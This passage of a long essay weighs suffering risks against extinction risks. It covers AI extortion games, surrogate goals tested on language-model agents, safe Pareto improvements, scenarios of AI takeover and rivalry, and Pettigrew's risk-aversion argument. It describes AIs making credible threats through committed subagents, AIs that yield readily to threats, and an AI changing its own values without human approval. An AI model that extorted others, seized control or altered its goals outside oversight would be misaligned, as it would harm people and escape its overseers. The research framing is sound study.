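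|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | No | 0% |
| 10% | −0.8 | No | 0% |
| 20% | 0.4 | Yes | 80% |
| 50% | 4 | Yes | 50% |
| 100% | 10 | Yes | 0% |

Suffering is most likely when the target yields just often enough to make threats worthwhile. A target that always yields prevents the suffering in this one game, but it loses 10 each time and gives other agents a reason to threaten it.

The threshold also depends on the cost of carrying out the threat. If cheap computing power cut the cost of creating the suffering from 2 to 0.1, the threatener would threaten any target it thought had more than about a 1% chance of giving in.

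Suppose the target would lose 10 by yielding, and the threatened suffering would be as bad for it as losing 50. If it considers only this one threat, it should yield when it thinks the probability that the threatener will follow through is above 1/5. The target has a reason to doubt that the threatener will, because carrying out the threat after a refusal would lose the threatener 2 and gain it nothing. A human blackmailer might well give up after a refusal. An AI could remove the doubt by building a subagent that has to carry out the threat and letting the target inspect the subagent's instructions.

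### Refusal and mistaken beliefs

If the target credibly commits to refusing every threat, *p* is zero and the threatener expects to lose 2, so it has no reason to threaten. A policy of refusing threats can therefore prevent the suffering without the target ever having to refuse one.

But a policy of always refusing deters only threateners who believe the target will stick to it. Suppose the target will always refuse, but the threatener thinks there is a 20% chance that it will yield. The threatener expects to gain 0.4, so it makes the threat. The target refuses, the threatener follows through, and both are worse off than if there had been no threat. If 95 out of 100 potential threateners understood the policy and five didn't, only those five would make threats, but all five would carry them out.

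Refusing to yield also deters a threatener only if it dislikes the loss it would take by carrying out the threat. If hurting its rival were worth 3 to a spiteful AI, carrying out the threat would leave it 1 better off after the loss of 2, even if the target never yielded. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers had investigated whether AI systems become spiteful if they train on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss, but had not yet published the results.

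A target that commits to refusing threats leaves threateners worse off, so they may try to punish it to discourage others from making the same commitment. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann points out that this punishment would fall on whatever the target cares about most. He suggests putting another safeguard in place first, but doesn't rule out refusal.

### Why rational agents might still fight

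War usually destroys things that both sides want, so we might expect capable AIs to avoid it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who observed that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting. The settlement would roughly reflect each side's chance of winning.

For example, suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 of them and leave the rest to the winner. If the first AI has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 48 units from a war, and the second can expect 32. A split of 60 and 40 is better for both. But if the first AI believes its chance is 80% and the second believes its own is 60%, they expect 64 and 48 units. These add up to 112, so no division of the 100 units can give both AIs as much as they expect from a war.

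Advanced AIs might avoid this mistake by inspecting each other, but the ability to make binding commitments could create a different problem. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that want the same resource. Each can build a successor that will always demand 60% of it. If it takes time to verify what the other has built, both may lock in their demands before either discovers that they are incompatible.

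An AI could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the other side had already committed to an incompatible one. But a rival who knew this would have reason to commit to a high demand, so each AI might decide it was safer not to make the promise. Threats can also lead to incompatible commitments, if one agent commits to carrying them out and the other to refusing them before either learns of the other's commitment.

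*Convergence and Compromise* expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would help groups with different values trade with each other. The technology that makes promises believable would presumably make threats believable too. Forethought thinks it isn't obvious that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable, or that all sides would agree to one.

Even rare threats could matter a great deal. Suppose 99% of all resources go to good lives and 1% to carrying out threats. If suffering counts 100 times as heavily as happiness for the same resources, the total is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe. Someone who weighs the two equally would still consider that future very good.

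These arguments are almost entirely theoretical. Forethought notes that little has been written publicly about such threats, partly because people worry that discussing them could make them more likely. It does not estimate how often AIs would carry them out.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann's other safeguard, called a surrogate goal, makes threats harmless instead of preventing them. An agent called Alice adds a meaningless goal to her real ones, which is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. She cares strongly about this goal, so Bob, who would otherwise have threatened to kill her, threatens to make the sphere instead. If she refuses his demand and he carries out the threat, the result is a useless platinum sphere rather than her death.

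In the threat game, suppose the target yields half the time to either kind of threat. The threatener loses 2 if it creates suffering and 1.9 if it makes the sphere. Its expected gain is 4 from threatening suffering and 4.05 from threatening to make the sphere, so it should choose the sphere. The target is just as likely to give up its resources, but the chance of suffering falls from 50% to zero. Threateners also have no reason to punish the target for adopting the goal, since they lose nothing by it.

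The details are difficult to get right:

- **Pressure.** Bob might threaten Alice's life and make the sphere too. Baumann suggests making larger spheres worse in her eyes, so that Bob can increase the pressure with more platinum.
- **Credibility.** Once Alice has the goal, she has a reason to hide it, because people who know about it can use it against her. It is easier to announce the change beforehand, or to build the goal into an AI from the start. If Bob thinks the goal is a trick, he threatens her life as before, which is no worse than if she had never adopted it.
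- **Changing costs.** Better mining could make spheres cheap and threats more attractive. A shortage of platinum could send Bob back to threatening her life.
- **Several targets.** If Alice's relatives each choose a different surrogate goal, Bob may prefer to threaten her life, which puts pressure on the whole family at once.

Yudkowsky objected to a similar decoy because the AI would leave it out of the next version of itself. Baumann thinks the agent could commit to keeping its modified goals, though he admits it isn't clear how. The commitment would also have to let the agent change its goals for good reasons that nobody has thought of yet.

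### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to pay for spreading damaging rumors about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

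Simply instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step method did much better. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The researchers separated the steps partly because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less willing to yield to it.

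Further training on examples worked about as well, but it had more side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. Further training changed the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the three-step method.

In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to instruct them not to. An agent that yields to anything phrased as a threat is very easy to extort.

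The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind the models of late 2026. The tested models could only yield or refuse, whereas a real target might call the police or run advertisements to counter the rumors. The equivalent response to burning money isn't obvious. The experiments also tested only the target's side, because no threatener had to decide whether to believe that the target held the surrogate goal and threaten that goal instead.

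### Agreements that leave every side better off

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off regardless of how they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define it as a transformation *f* of the agents' strategies *p* such that, for every *p*,

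U(*f*(*p*)) ≥ U(*p*)

for each agent, with at least one agent strictly better off for some *p*. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or predict what would have happened without the change.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They can keep these demands but agree in advance that, if talks fail, both will attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. This is a modest improvement, since they still fight for control of the future. More ambitiously, they could agree to simulate the war and accept the result. But a sufficiently detailed simulation might contain soldiers who suffer, so even this could involve mind crime.

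In Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, there is a worked example based on the game of Chicken. Each of two players dares or swerves, and it is disastrous if both dare. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but swerving is always better for the second player. Before playing, they agree to write down their choices and then carry out prearranged actions and payments:

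| Written choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually concedes and the first pays 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery determines what they actually do: both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve.

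Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic problem as before and should make the same choices, but no result is worse for either of them and most are better. A player can accept the agreement whether they expect both to dare or both to swerve.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Their new methods, especially those with payments between players, made safe improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to choose, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

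The guarantee covers only the players. If a threatener creates minds that suffer, their suffering counts in the game only as much as a player cares about it. In extortion, the target does care, so an agreement that makes threats less harmful to the target should also help the victims. But two AIs indifferent to suffering could make an agreement that is better for both of them and worse for their workers.

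### Why agents might not use them

Agents may fail to agree on a safe improvement even if one exists. If each insists on the version that favors it most, they face another bargaining problem. An agreement could also encourage aggression, because an agent that expects failed talks to do less damage has less reason to moderate its demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. These include assumptions about what agents believe and how precisely they can verify each other's commitments. DiGiovanni now wants to relax or better understand these assumptions.

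The timing of a surrogate goal also matters. An AI that adopts one before choosing its demands will still dislike the consequences of a failed negotiation when it chooses them. But if its makers fix the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will protect them, they might demand too much.

Developers could also rule out these agreements by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The company could let the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it is impossible to reach a human, but an exception to a rule about an AI's values needs very careful wording.

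DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, and thinks the main risk is that someone rules them out too early. This forecast is a reason to think catastrophic conflict is less likely, but it is about AIs that don't exist yet. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun drafting policies for AI companies and is studying when trying to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

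### Fallback goals that invite threats

One of the fail-safes that Gloor recommends is giving an AI a simple fallback goal. If that goal were to reduce suffering, which might seem the natural choice, the AI would be an ideal target for extortion by any powerful rivals, who could threaten to create more suffering. Rivals would have no reason to make that threat against an AI that cared only about paperclips, and would threaten its paperclips instead.

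A goal that the AI could complete quickly would also be safer in this respect, since rivals would soon have nothing left to threaten. Developers who wanted the AI to reduce suffering could combine that aim with a surrogate goal or a credible policy of refusing to give in to threats, but the fallback would then depend on safeguards that are hard to build.

### Who has to survive for threats to work

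Unlike most routes to astronomical suffering, extortion needs a second powerful agent, and one of the two has to care about suffering. It can therefore happen in some futures with a powerful agent but not in others:

| Who holds power | End state | Could threats lead to suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival human groups with obedient AI | Human control | Yes |
| An AI that cares about suffering, alongside rivals that don't | Humans alive under AI, or AI without humans | Yes |
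| Several AIs, with nobody left who cares about suffering | AI without humans | Not by this route, though a war could cause suffering as a byproduct |
| One AI in full control | Humans alive under AI, or AI without humans | Only if it meets another civilization |
| Nobody | No powerful agent left | No |

Human extinction prevents suffering from threats only if no remaining powerful agent cares about suffering. An aligned AI that outlived its makers could still be a target. A single AI in full control has no rival to threaten it and no need to extort anything from the people it controls. If it later met aliens, either side could threaten the other, depending on which cared about suffering.

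Reducing the risk of extinction or of takeover by a single AI can therefore make this kind of suffering more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single indifferent AI kills everyone in 20% of futures, rival powers share control in 30%, and a single accountable government holds power in the other 50%. If threats lead to astronomical suffering in 5% of the futures with rivals, the overall risk from threats is 1.5%. Now suppose that a new safeguard prevents half of the takeovers:

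| What replaces the prevented takeovers | Extinction risk | Risk of suffering from threats |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20% | 1.5% |
| Rival powers | 10% | 2.0% |
| A single accountable government | 10% | 1.5% |

One way to prevent a single AI from taking over is to have several AIs of similar strength keep each other in check. But adding powers also adds possible conflicts, since two powers form one pair of rivals and ten form 45. Concentrating power would remove the rivals but make a permanent tyranny easier.

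These figures leave out the suffering that an indifferent AI might cause its own workers, so they don't show that a takeover would be better overall. Safeguards against war between AIs avoid some of the conflict between the two aims, because such a war could both kill everyone and give the combatants reasons to create suffering.

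## Whether preventing extinction makes astronomical suffering more likely

Preventing a pandemic or nuclear war that would have left no powerful agent should make astronomical suffering more likely, since the chance of such suffering is close to zero without such an agent. But most large pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor estimates an 80% to 93% chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space settlement. He is fairly sure that survivors would rebuild, but less sure that some people would always survive. The delay hardly matters, because galaxies last for billions of years. He cites Bostrom's calculation that, to a utilitarian, a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

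Gloor infers that preventing all such catastrophes would make space settlement 10% to 20% more likely. That seems too high as an overall figure, because his range implies a gain of 7 to 20 percentage points only in futures where a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. If a catastrophe had a 10% chance, preventing it would raise the overall probability of settlement by at most two percentage points.

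Gloor weighs this against the quality of the civilization that survivors would build. They might have worse values or more hostile neighbors. They would probably develop more slowly because the easily reached fossil fuels would be gone. Slower development might spread power more evenly, and it isn't clear how that would affect the chance of an arms race. Gloor thinks the rebuilt civilization would more likely than not be worse than the first, but he isn't very confident.

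A short calculation shows how much worse it would have to be. Let *s* be the suffering rate if no catastrophe happens, *r* the chance of recovery, and *s*′ the suffering rate after a recovery. Assume that without recovery there is no astronomical suffering. Preventing a catastrophe then changes the risk by

*s* − *r* × *s*′,

so prevention lowers the risk only if *s*′ is greater than *s*/*r*. With an invented *s* of 6%, the break-even points are:

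| Chance of recovery | Break-even suffering rate after recovery | How much worse than 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 11% |
| 93% | 6.5% | 8% |

Gloor tentatively concludes that preventing these catastrophes does slightly more to make astronomical suffering possible than to make it less likely. But given his recovery estimates, the conclusion reverses if a collapse would make the next civilization even 30% more dangerous.

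Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give some reasons to expect a worse civilization after a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. Survivors competing for scarce resources might develop AI in an arms race. Social progress over the last few centuries also looks unusual by historical standards, and nobody understands its causes well enough to count on it starting again. They roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes benefits the long-term future about half as much as preventing extinction. Efforts against pandemics and nuclear war may also get countries used to cooperating, which could help them manage AI.

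Gloor is a little more confident in his judgment of measures that help survivors rebuild after a collapse. He would expect a measure that did only this to increase the risk of suffering, because it would make settlement more likely in futures where things have already gone badly. But real measures have other effects. Stocks of alternative foods, for example, might only let survivors start from a higher base, which could be safer. He concludes that none of this work looks promising as a way to reduce astronomical suffering, which is a weaker claim than saying it does harm.

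### AI safety work

Gloor makes an exception for AI alignment because a misaligned superintelligence would probably settle space itself. He expects alignment work to have roughly no net effect on suffering or reduce it slightly if researchers give little attention to the worst outcomes, and to reduce it substantially if they give those outcomes a lot of attention. The difference comes from near misses, which may become more likely at first as alignment improves, and then less likely. He is more enthusiastic about AI policy, since preventing a careless race looks good from every moral perspective he considers.

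Michael St Jules is less sure about the exception. He reasons in three steps:

1. AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction, even when its purpose is to reduce suffering.
2. Lowering the risk of extinction raises some suffering risks, especially those that don't come from AI.
3. AI safety work may therefore raise the risk of suffering, depending on how the effects compare.

The second step is true of suffering that only surviving humans would cause. Whether preventing extinction increases total suffering also depends on what the AI would have done after killing everyone. St Jules's inference is therefore most worrying for people who expect that an AI would create almost no minds once humans were gone.

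Steven Byrnes, who answered him in the discussion, expects alignment research to help overall, though he doesn't claim to have a watertight argument that it can't make suffering more likely. He imagines two equally skilled teams who get an hour with the rulebook of a complicated new board game. One team studies the rules and plans, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. Byrnes would bet on the first team, even though it has no feedback yet and some of its ideas may be bad. He likewise thinks it is better for somebody to have thought about sign errors than for nobody to have.

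St Jules replied that research can backfire once other people use it. A publication might draw attention away from what its author considers most important. Learning about these possibilities left him unsure about nearly every intervention, and he now looks for combinations of projects whose risks offset each other.

Byrnes and St Jules eventually agreed on where they differ. Byrnes thinks most technical safety research helps on some plausible views and does no harm on any, while St Jules thinks this is true of much less of it. Byrnes also thinks that only a comparably clear and specific harm should outweigh a clear and specific benefit, just as a firefighter doesn't stop spraying a burning wall because something unforeseen might happen when the wall gets wet.

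That is a good answer to a general feeling that anything might backfire. But it doesn't resolve concerns about near misses and extortion, because those are specific harms with known mechanisms, and Byrnes himself acknowledges both. His rule therefore supports some kinds of safety work much more than others. Gloor's recommendations fit this well. He favors AI that people can correct after switching it on, early systems with limited aims like those Yudkowsky proposes, and research on how AIs can bargain without harming each other.

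### Whether survival is good in expectation

Someone could agree that survival makes astronomical suffering more likely and still want humanity to survive, because survival also makes enormous happiness possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the happiness probably outweighs the suffering on most moral views on which an action's rightness depends on its consequences for welfare.

They first imagine that today's world, with its people, farm animals and wild animals, spreads through space. Whether the total is positive or negative depends on how much insects count. If each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, their model gives a positive total, mostly because of happy humans. If each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, the total is negative because of suffering wild animals. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth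 of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, and there are so many insects that this difference changes the result. Several other inputs are also guesses that could reverse the result.

In their main argument, which is more abstract, Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what powerful future agents will want with what people today would want after careful reflection. The two could be parallel, so that future agents value the same things, unrelated, as with an AI that wants paperclips, or opposed, so that future agents want exactly what people today would most want to avoid. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the first two are both likely and the third very unlikely, because very few of the many things an agent could want are the precise opposite of human values. Even an AI that wants paperclips would not object to people being happy. They therefore expect many more resources to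 go to creating good lives on purpose than to creating bad ones on purpose.

They acknowledge that much of the feared suffering would be a side effect, which requires no opposed values. They answer that a mind designed to be as happy as possible could contain far more welfare for the same resources than a worker designed to do a job, so a modest amount of deliberate kindness could outweigh a great deal of neglect.

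This answer depends on whether happiness can make up for suffering. If it can, the argument is reasonable, though speculative. If it can't, or only at a very steep exchange rate, happy minds in one galaxy do little or nothing to offset the misery of workers in another. Gloor counts a view as downside-focused if, for example, it holds that reducing extreme suffering is 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best kind of happiness. Someone with such a view could accept all of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's predictions and still not think survival was good.

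The predictions can also be disputed. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues argued in a response that reducing extinction risk could have negative expected value. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* expects that humans could do terrible things even after reflection. They might accept vast suffering for the sake of vast happiness, punish heretics and enemies severely, or decide that freedom matters more than preventing harm. The support for eternal punishment in the survey on fanaticism also suggests that opposed values may be more common among humans than among all possible minds.

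Gloor considers a nearly ideal future about 40 times less likely than all settled futures with much less happiness combined. He also thinks that futures as bad as a galaxy of almost pure misery are very rare, and that most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain happiness. His views on these points are close to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's, so much of their disagreement about extinction comes from how they weigh suffering against happiness.

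Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that pessimists should be less relaxed about extinction. If humans die out, another species from Earth or a civilization from elsewhere may settle the same region of space. Human descendants are more likely than a replacement to share human values, so pessimists should expect the replacement to be even worse. This argument works only if a replacement is likely. It also assumes that shared values lead to less suffering, which near misses and extortion give some reason to doubt.

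Finally, they consider the reader most skeptical of their case, who is certain that preventing suffering takes priority and whose values differ from most people's. They think this reader should find most work against extinction unexciting or neutral, but should probably still welcome work to prevent extinction by misaligned AI. Gloor reaches a similar conclusion.

### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

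Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, reaches a much more extreme conclusion by changing the attitude to risk, without giving suffering extra weight. He assumes that the worst pain is exactly as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that tries to secure a long and happy future, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works toward a painless end for humanity. Either donation changes the probabilities very slightly. In the table, ε is one in ten billion, and one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life.

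| Future | Value | Probability without a donation | Effect of Happy Future Fund | Effect of Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | One in a million | +3ε | −2ε |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Nearly all the rest | +2ε | −2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | One in a thousand | −6ε | +6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | One in a billion | +ε | −2ε |

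The Happy Future Fund makes a miserable future a little more likely because it might secure a long future without making it a happy one. It still adds about two billion units of expected value, while the Quiet End Foundation loses about 2,000.

But many people don't choose by averages. Pettigrew describes a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, yet choosing the first seems sensible. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice allows this. It gives more weight to an option's worse outcomes and less to its better ones, by applying a function *R* to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome.

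Pettigrew uses *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, which is fairly mild. A birdwatcher with this attitude would be indifferent between the even chance of 100 species and about 35 species for certain. The weight of the best future is then

(10⁻⁶)^1.5 = 10⁻⁹,

and the weight of the worst is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

The long happy future was a thousand times as likely as the long miserable one, but it now has less weight. The ranking of the three options is reversed, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

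The reversal depends heavily on the invented probability of the best future. This attitude to risk sharply reduces the weight of that future because it is so unlikely. If its probability were above 36% and everything else stayed the same, the Happy Future Fund would come first. An optimist can therefore be as risk-averse as Pettigrew supposes and still reject the conclusion.

The argument also holds only if extinction leaves nobody who could create suffering. That fits the meteor strikes and nuclear wars he mentions, but not extinction caused by an AI that outlives humanity.

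Pettigrew then extends the argument to people who don't mind risk. He imagines a climber leading seven others, all on one rope, toward a dangerous section where a fall would injure everyone. She must decide for the group, knowing that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who might expose others to harm should give extra weight to the cautious among them. On this view, since most people dislike risk, everyone should make decisions about the far future cautiously, whatever their own attitude to risk.

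Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject this step. They doubt that other people's attitudes to risk matter here. They also appeal to the non-identity problem, a puzzle about choices that determine who will exist. The climbers exist whatever their leader decides, but different choices about humanity's future lead to different people existing, so there may be no fixed group whose caution the donor has to respect.

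Pettigrew doesn't recommend the Quiet End Foundation. He considers several replies, for instance that art and science add value to a happy future with no equally bad counterpart in a miserable one, and finds them somewhat ad hoc. He concludes that he hasn't found where the argument goes wrong, "though I remain hopeful that it does". He thinks it casts doubt on the longtermist case for preventing extinction, which has almost the same form. In 2024 he published a later version under the title *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

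### Surviving now and deciding later

Option value is one argument for preventing extinction while these questions remain unsettled. Extinction is irreversible, but a surviving humanity could study the questions for thousands of years and then decide not to settle space if that looked like a mistake. Gloor reports that some people think this argument makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone who is only 1% to 20% confident that creating happiness matters as much as preventing suffering.

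Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that the descendants would need better values or a better understanding of the consequences than people have today. They would also have to act on their conclusion despite strong economic reasons to expand, and coordinate so well that no group set off anyway.

People who met all these conditions would probably have settled space fairly humanely. The worst futures belong to those who don't meet them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for space settlement:

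| Correct moral view | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Downside-focused | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The four cases are equally likely. The option to stay home raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, so it is worth 2.5. It removes the −10 but not the −100, because indifferent agents don't care whether settlement is a mistake. In a separate model, where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option's estimated value was 0.07.

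The same table shows that raising the chance of good agents being in control from 50% to 60% would increase the average from −1.25 to 9. This gain of about 10 is four times the value of the option.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that if the inhabitants of a dystopia could reflect carefully and agree to stop, it wouldn't be much of a dystopia. A commenter adds that paperclip maximizers might also reflect for a long time before acting, perhaps on what color the paperclips should be. Another points out that keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of losing control. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide adds that if settlers leave before everyone has finished reflecting, the distances between stars will make it very hard for them to coordinate afterwards.

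Gloor still gives the argument some weight. Even careful reflection might leave some suffering to prevent, and later generations might discover existing suffering elsewhere in the universe that they could relieve. They might also come to value happiness more, in futures that contain a lot of it. He thinks option value becomes important for people who are seriously torn between moral views, but that it doesn't give people with only small doubts an overwhelming reason to prioritize preventing extinction.

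### Survival against the quality of surviving futures

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum debated part of this dispute as a practical choice. Its *Discussion Thread* asked people to consider whether the next talented person or funder with no preference of their own would do more good by preventing extinction or by improving surviving futures in other ways. The organizers counted AI systems as survivors because they thought most of the future's expected value probably lay in worlds where digital minds flourish.

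MacAskill's estimates favor the second choice, since he thinks this century is far more likely to change the value of the future than to prevent a future from existing. Hutchinson's argument about permanence favors the first choice, but *Beyond Existential Risk* offers a reply in its discussion of lock-in, which is that advanced AI could make a particular distribution of power permanent within people's lifetimes.

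Peter Wildeford objected in the *Discussion Thread* that preventing extinction and improving the future aren't as separate as people think, and pointed to work on global catastrophes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that pandemics and wars are far more likely to cause a collapse than to kill everyone. The same vaccine program may therefore mainly prevent extinction in one future and improve the world that survivors inherit in another.

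For someone worried about suffering, "making futures better" also combines two quite different aims, improving ordinary futures and preventing the worst ones, so a vote for it does not necessarily favor the second. Gloor imagines that 10% of futures stay roughly like the present, confined to Earth, and another 10% fill space with misery. Reducing the share of miserable futures from 10% to 9% would prevent vastly more suffering than turning all the Earthbound futures into paradise, because the miserable futures are so much larger.

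When announcing the symposium that accompanied the debate, Tremlett suggested asking whether any way of improving the future is as widely supported across moral views as preventing extinction. Preventing torture on an astronomical scale seems a good candidate, provided that the method does not affect good lives. Gloor notes that removing the suffering from an otherwise happy future would be good according to nearly every moral view, but only a few views imply that it would be good to prevent the whole future in order to remove that suffering.

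### Why downside-focused writers reject raising extinction risk

Gloor writes that downside-focused altruists, who care mainly about reducing suffering, should not increase the risk of extinction, even if survival makes astronomical suffering more likely. He says they should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering.

One of his reasons is that morality includes duties to other people as well as concern for suffering. They have plans, families and hopes for the future, and hardly anyone would welcome extinction on moral grounds. A catastrophe would also kill billions of people who want to live. So someone can prioritize suffering when deciding whom to help and still think it wrong to destroy what everyone else cares about.

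Uncertainty about the facts strengthens the case for cooperation. Suppose two people both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, and the other has become pessimistic after reading new arguments. If disagreement justified sabotage, each would have reason to wreck the other's work, even though they share values and one of them is mistaken about the facts. Both would do better if they agreed not to sabotage each other.

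Gloor's recovery estimates suggest a further reason not to cause a catastrophe. If 80% to 93% of catastrophes would only delay space settlement, causing one would most likely lead to mass death and, Gloor guesses, a more dangerous civilization afterwards. The calculation that makes prevention look slightly bad for suffering is therefore far from a case for causing a catastrophe.

Knutsson (2022) asks what people may do if they believe that extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He considers only moderate acts, such as setting priorities and weighing risks, and argues that many of them are permissible. One of his examples is how to divide resources between settling space and other aims. This position requires only that people may sometimes put another aim ahead of making humanity last longer, not that extinction is good in every respect or that people may bring it about.

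Gloor accepts work against extinction as part of a fair compromise because so many people care about survival, even though this work may be slightly harmful by downside-focused standards. In return, he thinks the same community should also fund targeted work against astronomical suffering to make up for the expected harm.

### Measures that avoid the trade-off

The measures that Sotala and Gloor prefer, which lower at least one of the two risks without raising the other, come in three kinds:

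| Effect | Example | Why it avoids the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers both risks | An enforceable agreement that slows a race to build AI | Developers have more time to check whether they can control an AI and whether its workers can suffer. |
| Lowers suffering risk only | A surrogate goal that makes threats harmless | Nobody's survival depends on whether a threatener makes a platinum sphere or creates suffering. |
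| Lowers extinction risk only | A shelter that protects people during an AI takeover | The survivors don't change what the AI builds or simulates. |

The last two examples depend on details, since surrogate goals might encourage aggression and an AI might experiment on the people it finds in a shelter. But these problems are much narrower than the question of whether humanity's survival is good or bad, and people who disagree on that question can work on these problems together.

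Gloor expects most good AI safety research to belong in the first row. Careful researchers want several layers of protection anyway when a problem is complex and unfamiliar, and many of those layers would prevent both extinction and terrible failures. He adds that if researchers come to believe powerful AI is only a few years away, they may have to choose between the approach most likely to succeed and the one that fails least badly. People with different values would then have more to disagree about.
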